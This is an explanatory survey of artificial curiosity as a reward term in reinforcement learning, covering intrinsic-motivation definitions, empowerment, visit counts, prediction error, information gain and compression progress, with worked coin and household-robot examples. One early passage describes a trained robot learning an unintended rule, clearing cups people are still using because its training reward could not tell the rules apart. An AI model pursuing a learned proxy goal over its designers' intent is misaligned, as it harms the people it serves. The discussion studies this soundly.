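# Curiosity as a part of an AI agent's reward, alongside pain and pleasure

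## Reward, exploration and what makes a motivation intrinsic

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have also rewarded agents for learning about their surroundings, whether or not the learning helps with the task. This extra reward is an artificial counterpart of curiosity. It can be combined with penalties for damage and rewards for met needs. These are called "pain" and "pleasure" for convenience, and the names don't imply that the agent feels anything.

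### The learning loop

A household robot with wheels and one arm might clear tables, load the dishwasher and drive back to its charging dock. At every step it receives observations from its cameras and touch sensors, and from these it computes a state, a summary of the situation such as "in the kitchen, holding a cup, battery at 60%". In noughts and crosses the observation is the state, but in a flat the current observation may not be enough to determine the state. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) gives the example of two doors that look alike but open onto different rooms. The agent can tell which one it faces only by remembering earlier observations.

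Given a state, the robot picks an action by its policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each available action. The reward function then assigns a number to what happened. Training pushes the policy towards a large return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for loading a dishwasher, and this reward comes ten steps later than the next reward. The 10 points are then multiplied by γ¹⁰, so they count for about 3.5 points now if γ = 0.9 and about 9 if γ = 0.99. A robot with a low γ therefore favors rewards that come sooner.

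Most useful actions, such as opening the dishwasher door, bring the robot no immediate reward. So the robot also learns a value function, an estimate of the return that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state, if it keeps to its policy. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm raises the values of the steps that led up to it. After enough trials, the open door has a high value even though it brings no reward itself.

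Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next. If someone locks the door between the hall and the kitchen, a robot with a world model can register the lock once, simulate the alternatives and go through the dining room, while a robot without one has to run into the door several times before its value estimates for that route drop. Many forms of artificial curiosity reward the agent when its world model makes errors or when the model improves.

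The reward function is part of the training set-up. The robot enters a new flat with a policy, and perhaps a value function and a world model, but these may not match the reward function that shaped them. Suppose that in every practice flat the cups on tables were dirty and the cups in cupboards were clean. "Put dirty cups in the dishwasher" and "put cups from tables in the dishwasher" would then have earned the same points, and a robot that learned the second would take away tea that someone is still drinking. So nobody can infer from the reward function what the robot wants, in the thin sense of what it steers towards.

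The literature often treats reward as defining the agent's goal. Nagel does so, and *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard textbook for the "reward hypothesis", on which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This is a fine account of how designers specify goals, but it is too strong as a prediction about a trained agent in unfamiliar surroundings. Nagel's own discussion of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing itself, points to varied practice as what narrows the gap between the reward and what the agent learns to value. A valuation that won one game by luck does not last through millions of varied games, because some opponent eventually exploits it. It survives where practice was less varied than the situations the agent later meets. By the same reasoning, rewarding a robot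 for learning during training does not guarantee that it will afterwards explore as its designer intended.

### Sparse reward

An agent that learns by trial and error needs to succeed occasionally. If loading the dishwasher takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options at each, a robot that acts at random will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Researchers call a reward sparse when an agent reaches it this rarely. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come from a key at the end of an exact path over ladders and ropes. Nagel cites an estimate that random play reaches the key once in 500,000 attempts. AlphaZero needed no curiosity to learn chess, because a game averages about forty moves a side and always ends in a result.

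A robot that has found some reward must still choose between exploiting what it knows and exploring. Suppose it knows a forty-step route to the kitchen through the hall. It can keep using that route, or it can try a door it has never opened, which may lead to a fifteen-step route or only to a broom cupboard. An agent that only exploits gets stuck with the first tolerable option it finds. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy policy, which takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one on, say, one step in twenty. This is enough in a small world, but in the flat, a random step towards the unopened door is followed by about nineteen steps back towards the hall. Random actions are also as likely to involve things the robot knows well as things it doesn't. A curiosity term gives the unopened door value before the robot has found any task reward behind it.

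### The combined reward

With all the parts in place, the number that the robot receives at each step is

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity term + pleasure term − pain term

The task term rewards what the designer wants done. The curiosity term rewards learning about the flat, and the weight β sets how much that learning counts relative to the other terms. The pleasure term rewards met needs, such as a charged battery, and the pain term grows with damage or danger. The learning algorithm can use the sum of these terms as its reward. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by the developmental robotics researchers Oudeyer and Kaplan, describes curiosity-like measures as rewards that the agent generates for itself and that an ordinary algorithm can use together with rewards from other sources.

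The weight on curiosity, β, can change which action the robot chooses. In this example, putting a cup on its shelf gives 1 task point. Opening an unfamiliar cupboard gives no task points, but its curiosity term is 0.8, and a scrape from the hinge subtracts 0.1 for pain. At β = 0.5, opening the cupboard gives a total reward of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the robot shelves the cup if it looks no further ahead. At β = 2, the total is 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, so it opens the cupboard first. The algorithm receives only the total. The designer divides it into task, curiosity, pleasure and pain, and so needs a principled way to decide which rewards belong in which category.

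### Three accounts of intrinsic motivation

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A pupil who does homework for fear of punishment is extrinsically motivated, and so is one who does it, even wholeheartedly, for the sake of a career. The usual laboratory measure is free choice. Participants work on a task, with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them this part is over and leaves them alone with the task and some distractions. More time spent on the task during this period indicates stronger intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci report a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance weakened intrinsic motivation.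 The agent's combined reward has no such effect, because task points can outweigh the curiosity term but do not reduce it.

The definition is hard to apply to machines. A robot with a fixed policy will keep loading the dishwasher when its task reward is switched off and it is left alone, because it was trained to. The free-choice measure therefore can't show whether the robot is intrinsically motivated. It is also unclear what "inherent satisfaction" could mean for an agent whose motives are all represented as numbers. Oudeyer and Kaplan remark that a distinction based on whether an activity serves some further end can become circular.

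Theories of the 1930s and 1940s traced all behaviour to food, reproduction and the avoidance of injury, either directly or by learned association. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 essay, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne (1970) collects examples of animal behaviour that do not fit these theories. Hungry rats inspect a new feature of their surroundings before they eat. Birds approach strange objects at some risk to their lives. Monkeys shut in a box will work for up to nineteen hours at opening a door just to see the next room. Exploration also begins so soon after birth that the young animal has had little chance to learn that it leads to food. Nagel adds evidence from octopuses, which handled shellfish more when hungry than when full but handled plastic toys equally often in both conditions, so they probably did not mistake the toys for food.

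Hunger and fear do not explain exploration, but they do affect it. Berlyne's group let rats press a bar for a change of light. In fifteen-minute training sessions, rats injected with saline averaged 11.7 presses for an unfamiliar change and 4.8 for a familiar one. Rats on methamphetamine, which raises arousal, averaged 3.9 for the unfamiliar change and 9.0 for the familiar one. People who are in pain, afraid or hungry are also less inclined to seek novelty, and animals flee from an object that is strange enough. In *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) give the evidence for avoidance of novelty the same weight as the evidence for attraction to it. A curiosity term with a fixed β does not let the attraction to novelty weaken or reverse in these ways.

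Berlyne held that animals are drawn to novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity, which he called collative properties. Each depends on a comparison, such as between a present sight and a remembered one or between an event and an expectation. Oudeyer and Kaplan turn this into a definition that engineers can apply, in which a motivation is intrinsic if its strength depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what the stimuli mean. A reward for surprising situations of any kind meets this definition, but a reward for finding food to keep the body in balance does not, because computing it requires knowing which signal stands for food or energy. Lintunen and colleagues still used essentially this definition in 2025.

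The test is like swapping the cables from the robot's thermometer and its battery gauge. A reward for prediction errors would work as before, because its formula doesn't include temperature or charge. But a robot rewarded for a full battery would now be rewarded for being in a warm room instead.

Oudeyer and Kaplan accept that, under this test, a reward can be intrinsic even if it leads a robot to explore very little. For example, a reward that is highest where the robot predicts best keeps it with what is familiar, but still counts as intrinsic because it is calculated by comparing information without regard to meaning. Curiosity is therefore only one kind of intrinsic motivation, and Oudeyer and colleagues concede that scientists have not settled on a working definition of curiosity.

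Engineers often use "intrinsic" to mean "coming from inside the agent", which Oudeyer and Kaplan regard as a plain confusion. A pupil who studies to further career plans has a motive that comes from within, but it is still extrinsic. Location doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic motives in biology either, since the neurons that register thirst are in the forebrain, as Nagel notes. A robot's battery gauge and its world model are both inside its casing, but only rewards based on the world model count as intrinsic.

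### Knowing and being able

Rewards that pass the test still differ in what they measure. Knowledge-based motivation depends on how the agent's predictions compare with what it then observes. Competence-based motivation depends on how close the agent comes to a goal it set itself. A robot playing with a ball gets a knowledge-based reward from watching where the ball rolls and a competence-based reward from getting it into a basket. The two can differ widely because an agent may predict very well something it cannot change.

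Empowerment is the best-known measure on the side of ability. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own sensors n steps later:

empowerment = max I(actions over n steps ; sensor reading afterwards)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the sensor reading carries about which actions the agent chose, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the sensors can tell apart. On open floor, the robot's four possible moves lead to four places, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If the robot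 is lifted off the ground, its empowerment is zero. This is the limiting case that *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes, in which every action leads to the same next state. Empowerment is also zero if the robot cannot sense its position, because influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count.

Empowerment measures what the robot could do. The random choices that achieve the maximum are used only to measure it, and *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that an empowerment-driven agent does not act by making them. It moves towards states where its empowerment is high. When Klyubin and colleagues gave a simulated cart with a hinged pole no other task, the cart balanced the pole. They compare empowerment to sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which widens what its owner can do next.

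Researchers disagree about how to classify empowerment. Oudeyer and Kaplan list it under knowledge-based motivation, presumably because it uses information theory and involves no self-set goals. Lintunen and colleagues use methods derived from it to formalise the psychological need for competence. Grouping it with competence is better, because once the robot has learned everything about the flat, it gets no more reward for learning, but an unlocked door still provides as many bits of empowerment as before.

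The choice of sensors can bring meaning back into the measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to select which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow a measure to use only some of the agent's channels, but a designer who includes the channels for cupboards and leaves out the one for the cat has chosen them by what they represent, even if the formula doesn't show it.

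### A battery, a bruise, some praise and a box

Ryan and Deci would call a robot's motive to recharge a low battery extrinsic because driving to the dock has a separable outcome, the charge. Berlyne would also call it extrinsic, because the charge repairs a bodily deficit. In the combined reward, it falls under the pleasure term. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, the answer depends on how the reward is defined. A reward for a full gauge is extrinsic. But a robot with a flat battery can do nothing, so its empowerment is zero, and a robot rewarded for empowerment over a long enough horizon would learn to dock even though its reward doesn't mention the battery. That reward passes the rewiring test. The trip to the dock is still extrinsic, but it serves an intrinsic motive, much like Oudeyer and Kaplan's example of a child who dislikes cycling but cycles to the tennis court.

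The damage sensor belongs to the pain term under any of the definitions, but its readings can also be hard to predict. Nagel describes an experiment in which people waited four minutes in a room with a box of trick pens. Pens with red stickers always gave a shock, those with green stickers never did, and those with yellow stickers might. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green and 1.03 red, risking pain to find out what the yellow ones would do. A damage sensor can likewise feed the curiosity term, which gives the robot a reason to touch the hot stove even though the pain term gives it a reason not to.

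Praise from a user can serve as a reward to work for or as information about how the work is going. Ryan and Deci class work done for a teacher's approval as extrinsic, and a reward that fires when the robot recognises "well done" fails the rewiring test, because someone had to tell it which sounds count as praise. But Ryan and Deci also report that positive feedback strengthens intrinsic motivation by making people feel competent, provided they also feel that they act of their own accord. A robot could similarly use "well done" as evidence that it had reached a goal of its own, and that use would fall under competence.

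If the robot opens a closed box to look for a missing spoon, its motive is extrinsic. If it opens the box only to find out what is inside, the motive is intrinsic under all three definitions. It is harder to say what triggers this motive. Nagel gives the example of a sealed envelope on a hall table that one has promised not to open. Three days later the envelope looks the same and has violated no expectation, but curiosity about it has grown. A reward based only on past surprises would be zero for an agent standing in front of the envelope or the box. The agent also has to register that the contents are unknown and that opening the lid would change this.

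### Information or knowledge

The robot might be seeking information about the box or knowledge of what is in it. Psychologists use both "information" and "knowledge" but seldom say how the two are related. Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which seeks informative stimulation, from epistemic curiosity, which seeks knowledge. On Nagel's reading, he attributed only perceptual curiosity to animals.

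The case for information is partly experimental. Rhesus monkeys give up juice to learn early how a gamble has come out, though they can't use the answer. They give up the most when the odds are near fifty-fifty, where the answer carries the most information in the mathematical sense. Nagel counters with an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Static on a television screen is as rich in information, by that same measure, as a picture can be, but it is dull because it holds no pattern that anyone could come to know. The monkeys' behaviour fits either view, since a monkey that receives the information also comes to know the result.

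The philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a harder objection to treating knowledge as the target of curiosity. To desire something, a creature needs some concept of it, and a bee has no concept of knowledge. He argues that a lost bee is moved by the question of where the hive is, and that its looping flight tends to lead it to the answer without the bee representing its own ignorance. Carruthers later added inner signals meaning roughly "not known" and "learning is happening", but he wavers over whether knowledge or mere belief satisfies curiosity. Nagel objects that if belief is enough, a false answer ends curiosity as well as a true one does, and it is then hard to see why evolution would have favoured a drive that makes animals decisive without making their beliefs accurate.

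Nagel proposes separating the signal behind a motivation from the motivation's function. Thirst works through neurons that track ion concentrations, but its function is to keep the whole body supplied with water. Similarly, curiosity works through surprise, and its function is to help an agent gain knowledge faster. An animal can be curious without a concept of knowledge, as long as it can be surprised and learn from surprise. Knowledge here means a state that one can be in only if its content is true. A person or a robot that sees a box labelled "tea" may be sure that it holds tea, but doesn't know that it does if the box actually holds screws.

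This account is persuasive for animals, and it answers Carruthers without attributing self-reflection to bees. But it relies heavily on natural selection to connect surprise with truth, and Nagel grants that an illusion can surprise an animal into a false belief. A household robot did not evolve by natural selection. Its designer may intend the curiosity term to produce knowledge, but the formula can use only the predictions, observations and degree of uncertainty available inside the robot when the reward is calculated. The robot that reads "tea" on the lid and stops wondering has reduced its uncertainty about the box just as much as one that looked inside.

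## How an increase in understanding is measured

A robot cannot measure its understanding directly, so a curiosity formula has to rely on records the robot keeps. Researchers have based formulas on how often the robot has met a situation, how badly it predicted what happened, how much an event changed its beliefs, and how much its predictions then improved. All of these formulas usually give a high score to a door the robot has never opened. But they give different scores to some very simple objects, and those differences show how each formula defines understanding.

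Suppose the robot's flat contains a lamp and two coins. The robot knows the lamp is always on and one of the coins is fair. The other is a trick coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. The robot can learn something about how this world works only from the trick coin's first toss, so a good measure of learning should reward only that toss.

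### Counting visits

The simplest measure is a tally. The robot keeps a counter for every state, adds one at each visit and receives

curiosity term = 1/√N

where N includes the present visit. A first visit earns 1 point, a fourth earns 0.5 and a hundredth earns 0.1. The square root has a statistical basis. If the robot estimates how often a sticky drawer opens by averaging over its attempts, its margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows the uncertainty that remains. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the bonus to a 2008 algorithm that keeps a count for each pair of state and action and comes with a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

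A tally measures understanding by familiarity. If the robot counts what it sees each time it looks, it earns a total of 18.6 points for a hundred glances at the lamp. It earns the same for a hundred tosses of the trick coin, which always lands on the same side. Heads and tails have separate counters, so the robot earns 25.5 points for the fair coin if each side comes up fifty times. The tally therefore gives the most points for the fair coin, even though the robot has nothing to learn from it.

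Counters also become useless in a large world. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Even with ten bins for each number, a full table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries. A camera makes the problem worse because the robot almost never receives exactly the same pixels twice, so almost every view of the hallway would count as new.

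Bellemare and colleagues' answer is the pseudo-count. The agent trains a density model, which assigns a probability to any image on the strength of the images it has trained on so far. When an image x arrives, the agent reads off its probability ρ, trains the model on x once, and reads off the new probability ρ′. A plain tally with N sightings of x among n images would have gone from N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Setting ρ and ρ′ equal to these two fractions and solving for N gives

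pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability of a hallway view rises from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, and the robot treats the view as if it had seen it about twice. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. The bonus is β/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Similar images share counts, so the hallway doesn't count as new if someone moves a coat.

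Bellemare and colleagues tried this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting point about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-count was correctly higher for the starting point, but both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts and in a different ratio.

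Training the density model on an image must never lower the probability it assigns to that image. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which moved the method to a neural network, adds that the model's learning rate must fall over time. With a constant rate, the pseudo-count levels off even if the robot keeps returning to the same place.

The result for the coins also depends on what the density model already contains. A model that starts with no knowledge roughly reproduces the ordinary tally. If the model's probability of heads is fixed at 50%, it doesn't change when heads comes up, so the pseudo-count is infinite and the agent correctly gets no reward for the fair coin. But the formula fails for the trick coin, because one toss raises the probability of heads from 50% to 100%, and the two equations have no consistent solution for a jump to certainty.

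Designers must also decide when to reset the counters. Training usually runs in episodes, each with a fresh start. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compares the lifetime bonus 1/√N with a per-episode bonus that gives 1 for the first visit in each episode and 0 after that. In a maze of connected rooms that varied between episodes, the per-episode bonus succeeded and the lifetime bonus failed. A robot that practises in a different flat each day would have a similar problem with the lifetime bonus. Its count for "doorway" soon grows large, and it then gets almost no reward for going through a door in a flat it has never seen. In a single fixed flat the per-episode bonus is the worse choice, because it rewards the robot for repeating the same tour every day.

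### Missing a prediction

A robot with a world model can be rewarded for its mistakes. If the model gave probability p to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂ p

An event with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability one eighth carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. When the model predicts quantities instead of probabilities, designers use the squared distance between prediction and observation. Both measures treat understanding as the ability to predict what comes next. They take little extra computation, because the robot already makes the prediction and only has to compare it with the outcome.

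Schmidhuber's early system, from 1990, earned reward in proportion to its prediction errors. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) admits that it "optimistically assumed" the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The assumption fails for the fair coin, because the predictor can't get better at predicting it. The lamp gives no surprise and the trick coin gives 1 bit on its first toss and nothing afterwards, but the fair coin gives 1 bit on every toss for as long as the robot keeps tossing it.

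An agent that sees through a camera can have the same problem with anything that moves unpredictably. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf's pixels go next, so an agent that earns reward for errors in predicting pixels will keep watching, although the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues divide the things that can change an image into those the agent controls, those it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and those it can't control and that don't affect it. A good summary of the scene would include the agent's own arm and the car but leave out the leaves.

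Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module tries to learn such a summary. An encoder network turns each image into a list of features, 288 numbers in their experiments. An inverse model then receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. Training on this guess shapes the encoder, and because leaves give no clue to the action, nothing in the training favours features that describe leaves. A forward model takes the present features and the action and predicts the next features. The error of this last prediction is the reward:

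curiosity term = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The factor η sets its scale. Besides its policy, the agent has to store and train the encoder and both models.

This filter is cruder than the argument for it, because it can leave out things worth learning about. A car with another driver can run the agent over, but its movements reveal little about what the agent just did, so they are of little use to the inverse model. If the robot can either toss a coin or leave it on the table, seeing the coin in the air shows which it did, but the face that lands upwards doesn't. Ideal features for the inverse model would therefore leave the face out. The robot would then earn nothing for tossing the fair coin, but it would also earn nothing for finding out which way the trick coin lands.

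Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take another route and change the question that the agent has to answer. They list four reasons why a prediction can fail: the model has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has not found the best fit. Only the shortage of examples is a sign of novelty. Random Network Distillation uses a target network whose weights are random and stay frozen. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and the reward is its error:

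curiosity term = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The same observation always produces the same target numbers, so the target isn't random, and the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to copy it. The remaining prediction error comes mostly from having too few examples. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture grew.

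The method computes a prediction error, but it estimates novelty and doesn't predict anything about the future. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) groups it with measures of prediction error, while *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) classes it as novelty detection, which is closer to what it does. The agent gets some reward for seeing the lamp and each face of the coins until their pictures become familiar, so even the fair coin stops producing a reward after a while. The trick coin, like the lamp, produces a reward for a new picture but not for a new rule.

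The method is attractive because it takes little computation, only a single pass through a network for each batch of observations. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible image, including images from rooms the robot has never entered. If it did, nothing would look new. *Self-supervised network distillation* nevertheless lists the fading of the signal as a serious drawback, along with the need to initialise the random network properly.

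### Changing beliefs

For information gain, the robot needs beliefs about rules as well as predictions about events. It keeps a set of hypotheses θ about how the world works, with a probability for each. After an observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the rest. The reward compares the new belief, called the posterior, with the old one, the prior:

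information gain = Σ posterior(θ) × log₂ [posterior(θ) / prior(θ)]

This sum over all hypotheses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the trick coin lands heads, the probability of "always heads" rises from 0.5 to 1 and that of "always tails" falls to 0, so the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Later tosses don't change these probabilities, so the robot earns nothing from them. For the fair coin, the robot has only one hypothesis, which already has probability 1, so it can't earn anything from any toss. It earns nothing from the lamp for the same reason.

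Information gain and surprise are closely related. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor,

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

where noise is the randomness that would remain if the robot knew the true rule. For the fair coin the sum is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the trick coin's first toss it is 1 = 1 + 0. Most things in a flat are mixtures. Take a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The robot expects heads with probability 0.75, which makes the average surprise 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is information about which coin it has, and 0.50 bits is noise, because half the time the coin is fair and its toss carries a full bit of randomness.

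The total gain also tracks the evidence the robot collects. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines one policy as exploring better than another if its records can stand in for the other's but not the reverse. It proves that undiscounted total information gain is always higher for the better policy, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Count bonuses and surprise have no such guarantee, since both also reward known randomness. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the reward for information gain shrinks towards zero as the agent learns the dynamics.

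Information gain is hard to compute when the world model is a neural network, because θ then stands for all the network's weights, and Bayes' rule requires an integral over every possible setting of them. Houthooft and colleagues' algorithm, VIME, approximates the answer. An ordinary network stores one number for each weight, but VIME's network stores the mean and width of a bell curve, and the width represents the uncertainty about that weight. For each transition, VIME calculates how training on it would change the curves, and uses the divergence between the new curves and the old ones as the information gain.

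If one weight has a mean of 0.30 and a width of 0.10, moving the mean to 0.35 counts as 0.18 bits. With a width of 0.50, the same move would count for one twenty-fifth as much, because the network was less certain of the old value. VIME (Houthooft et al.) roughly doubles the memory for the model and adds a small training calculation, limited to a single step, for every transition. It also divides each gain by the median of recent gains, so the reward is no longer in bits and measures only how informative a transition was relative to recent ones.

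VIME calculates the gain after the event. A robot can also calculate the expected gain beforehand by averaging over the outcomes it considers possible, and *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) does this for small worlds where the model is a table. For Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural world model and practises inside it, the same paper uses a retrospective measure, which compares the model's prediction of the present state with its estimate after the observation arrives. The paper calls this information gain too, but it measures a change in belief about the present state rather than about the rules. With the fair coin, a good model would go from even odds to certainty about the result on every toss, a change of 1 bit, so in this example the measure is the same as surprise.

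A more faithful shortcut is to train several predictors and reward disagreement among them. In Plan2Explore, as *CIG* (2026) describes it, an ensemble of M predictors all forecast the next state, and

curiosity term = variance of the M forecasts

averaged over the features of the state. With enough experience of the fair coin, every member puts heads at 50%, so the variance is zero. Before the trick coin's first toss, half the members might be sure of heads and half sure of tails, which gives a variance of 0.25 in the predicted probability of heads. After they train on the toss they all agree. No member has to store a distribution over its weights, and the robot can calculate disagreement about places it has only imagined.

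But disagreement measures uncertainty only to the extent that the ensemble's members have learned different things. If they have all learned to predict what is in a kitchen box from its label, they will all predict tea in a box that is labelled "tea" but holds screws, and the robot will earn no curiosity reward for lifting the lid.

### Getting better at predicting

Learning progress rewards the improvement itself. The robot compares its world model from before an observation with the model after training on it:

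learning progress = error of the old model − error of the new model

If errors are measured in bits, the trick coin's first toss scores 1 − 0 = 1, because the old model gave heads a probability of one half and the new one gives it certainty. The fair coin scores 1 − 1 = 0 on every toss, and the lamp scores 0 − 0 = 0. Learning progress and information gain give the same scores on these devices. They differ on the coin that may be fair or two-headed, where expected learning progress is 0.36 bits and expected information gain is 0.31. Learning progress is higher because the new model is tested on the same toss it has just learned from. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that learning progress is, on average, at least as large as information gain when each outcome depends only on the chosen action and a fixed hidden rule.

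Schmidhuber's compression progress extends the test to everything the robot has ever seen. A model that predicts well can also compress, since a record needs to contain only what the model would have got wrong. The agent stores its entire history of observations, actions and rewards, keeps trying to find a better compressor for it, and receives

curiosity term = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

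where C is the number of bits needed to reproduce the history. Both compressors must work on the same history. Otherwise a robot could run the old one on a recording of a busy street and the new one on a recording of a dark cupboard, and the difference would look like a great discovery.

Compression progress rewards a robot for explaining old observations as well as for making new ones. Suppose a small light on the smoke alarm is on at one glance and off at the next, over and over. A model that tracks only how often the light is on puts it at 50%, so recording a hundred glances takes 100 bits, as many as a hundred tosses of a fair coin. If the robot finds the rule "the opposite of last time", and the rule takes 10 bits to write down, the same record shrinks to about 10 bits and the robot gets a reward of about 90. It can find the rule overnight with its cameras off. Information gain gives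 no reward for this, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have had the alternating rule among its hypotheses from the start and would have drawn every conclusion as the glances came in. Real learners have limited computing power and often work things out late, so compression progress describes their understanding better.

It also gives nothing for darkness, which is already as compressed as it can be, or for Schmidhuber's television static, which can't be compressed at all. For the trick coin, the result depends on what is counted. The first toss saves 1 bit if we count only the bits that the record needs once the model is in place. Schmidhuber's strict measure counts the length of the whole program that reproduces the history, and storing the fact "heads" makes that program longer by about the 1 bit it saves.

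Storing the agent's whole history is easier than computing the reward from it. Schmidhuber estimates that a lifetime of human sensory input at 10⁵ bits a second, roughly the rate of a film, comes to less than 40 terabytes and would fit in half the capacity of a human brain. To compute the reward, both the old compressor and each new one have to run over the whole history. That can take many time steps, so the reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it.

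Several results connect compression progress and learning progress with the other measures. Houthooft and colleagues show that, with a perfect approximation, improvement in compression equals information gain with the prior and posterior swapped in the formula. They found no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments, which they put down to the versions agreeing when beliefs change only slightly. Bellemare and colleagues look at the learning progress of a density model, log ρ′ − log ρ, and prove for a broad class of models that

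information gain ≤ learning progress ≤ 1/pseudo-count

The most accurate measure of what an agent has just learned is not necessarily the best incentive for finding out what it will need to know. A theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if its exploration bonus falls as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. A reward for immediate information gain falls at least that fast, so the agent may stop exploring too soon. A bonus that falls as 1/√N keeps it exploring longer.

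For a long time, learning progress was more popular as a theoretical idea than as something to implement. Schmidhuber's 1991 system used a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues still knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) measures it with two networks, and its tests include environments with random observations and random effects of actions.

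Elmoznino and colleagues avoid retraining by using a sequence model that picks up the rules of a new environment from the record in its input. They reward an observation by how much better the model predicts everything that comes later when it sees that observation than when the observation is masked. With the trick coin's first toss masked, the second toss has even odds again, so the first earns a reward of 1 bit. As the runs get longer, the reward approaches information gain in settings like the coins, where outcomes depend only on the action and the hidden rule. They also prove that no formula built from finitely many of such a model's predictions matches information gain in every environment where each state also affects the next, as when a robot moves through a flat.

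### What designers use now

Later measures that build on visit tables, the original pseudo-counts and VIME have mostly replaced them. Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards inside one modern agent, DreamerV3, where the curiosity term scores imagined sequences before the agent acts. In their comparison, the strongest rewards for controlling simulated bodies from their joint sensors include ensemble disagreement, the measure from *CIG*, which uses the same ensemble but takes account of earlier steps in an imagined sequence, and Never Give Up, which multiplies per-episode novelty by lifetime novelty. Never Give Up is also the best overall in tasks where the agent learns from images and has to combine several steps. Plain prediction error does very well in one such task, a game of gathering and crafting.

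Multiplying two measures is a simple way to require both. One of the baselines in *CIG* multiplies a per-episode novelty bonus by ensemble disagreement, so the robot earns reward only in places that are new in the current episode and that its models still disagree about.

The same families are also used to train language models, where it is less obvious what a "state" is. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts current methods by the unit of text whose novelty they reward. *Count Counts* (2025) applies the pseudo-count to chains of reasoning. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for producing sentences that are surprising by the model's own probabilities, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. INTUITOR does nearly the reverse and uses the model's certainty about its own output as the only reward. A sentence is surprising in this sense when the model was unlikely to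 write it. The formula is the same one that gives a fair coin 1 bit a toss, but it is applied to the model's own output rather than to an event in the world that the model failed to predict.

### Formulas, costs and scores

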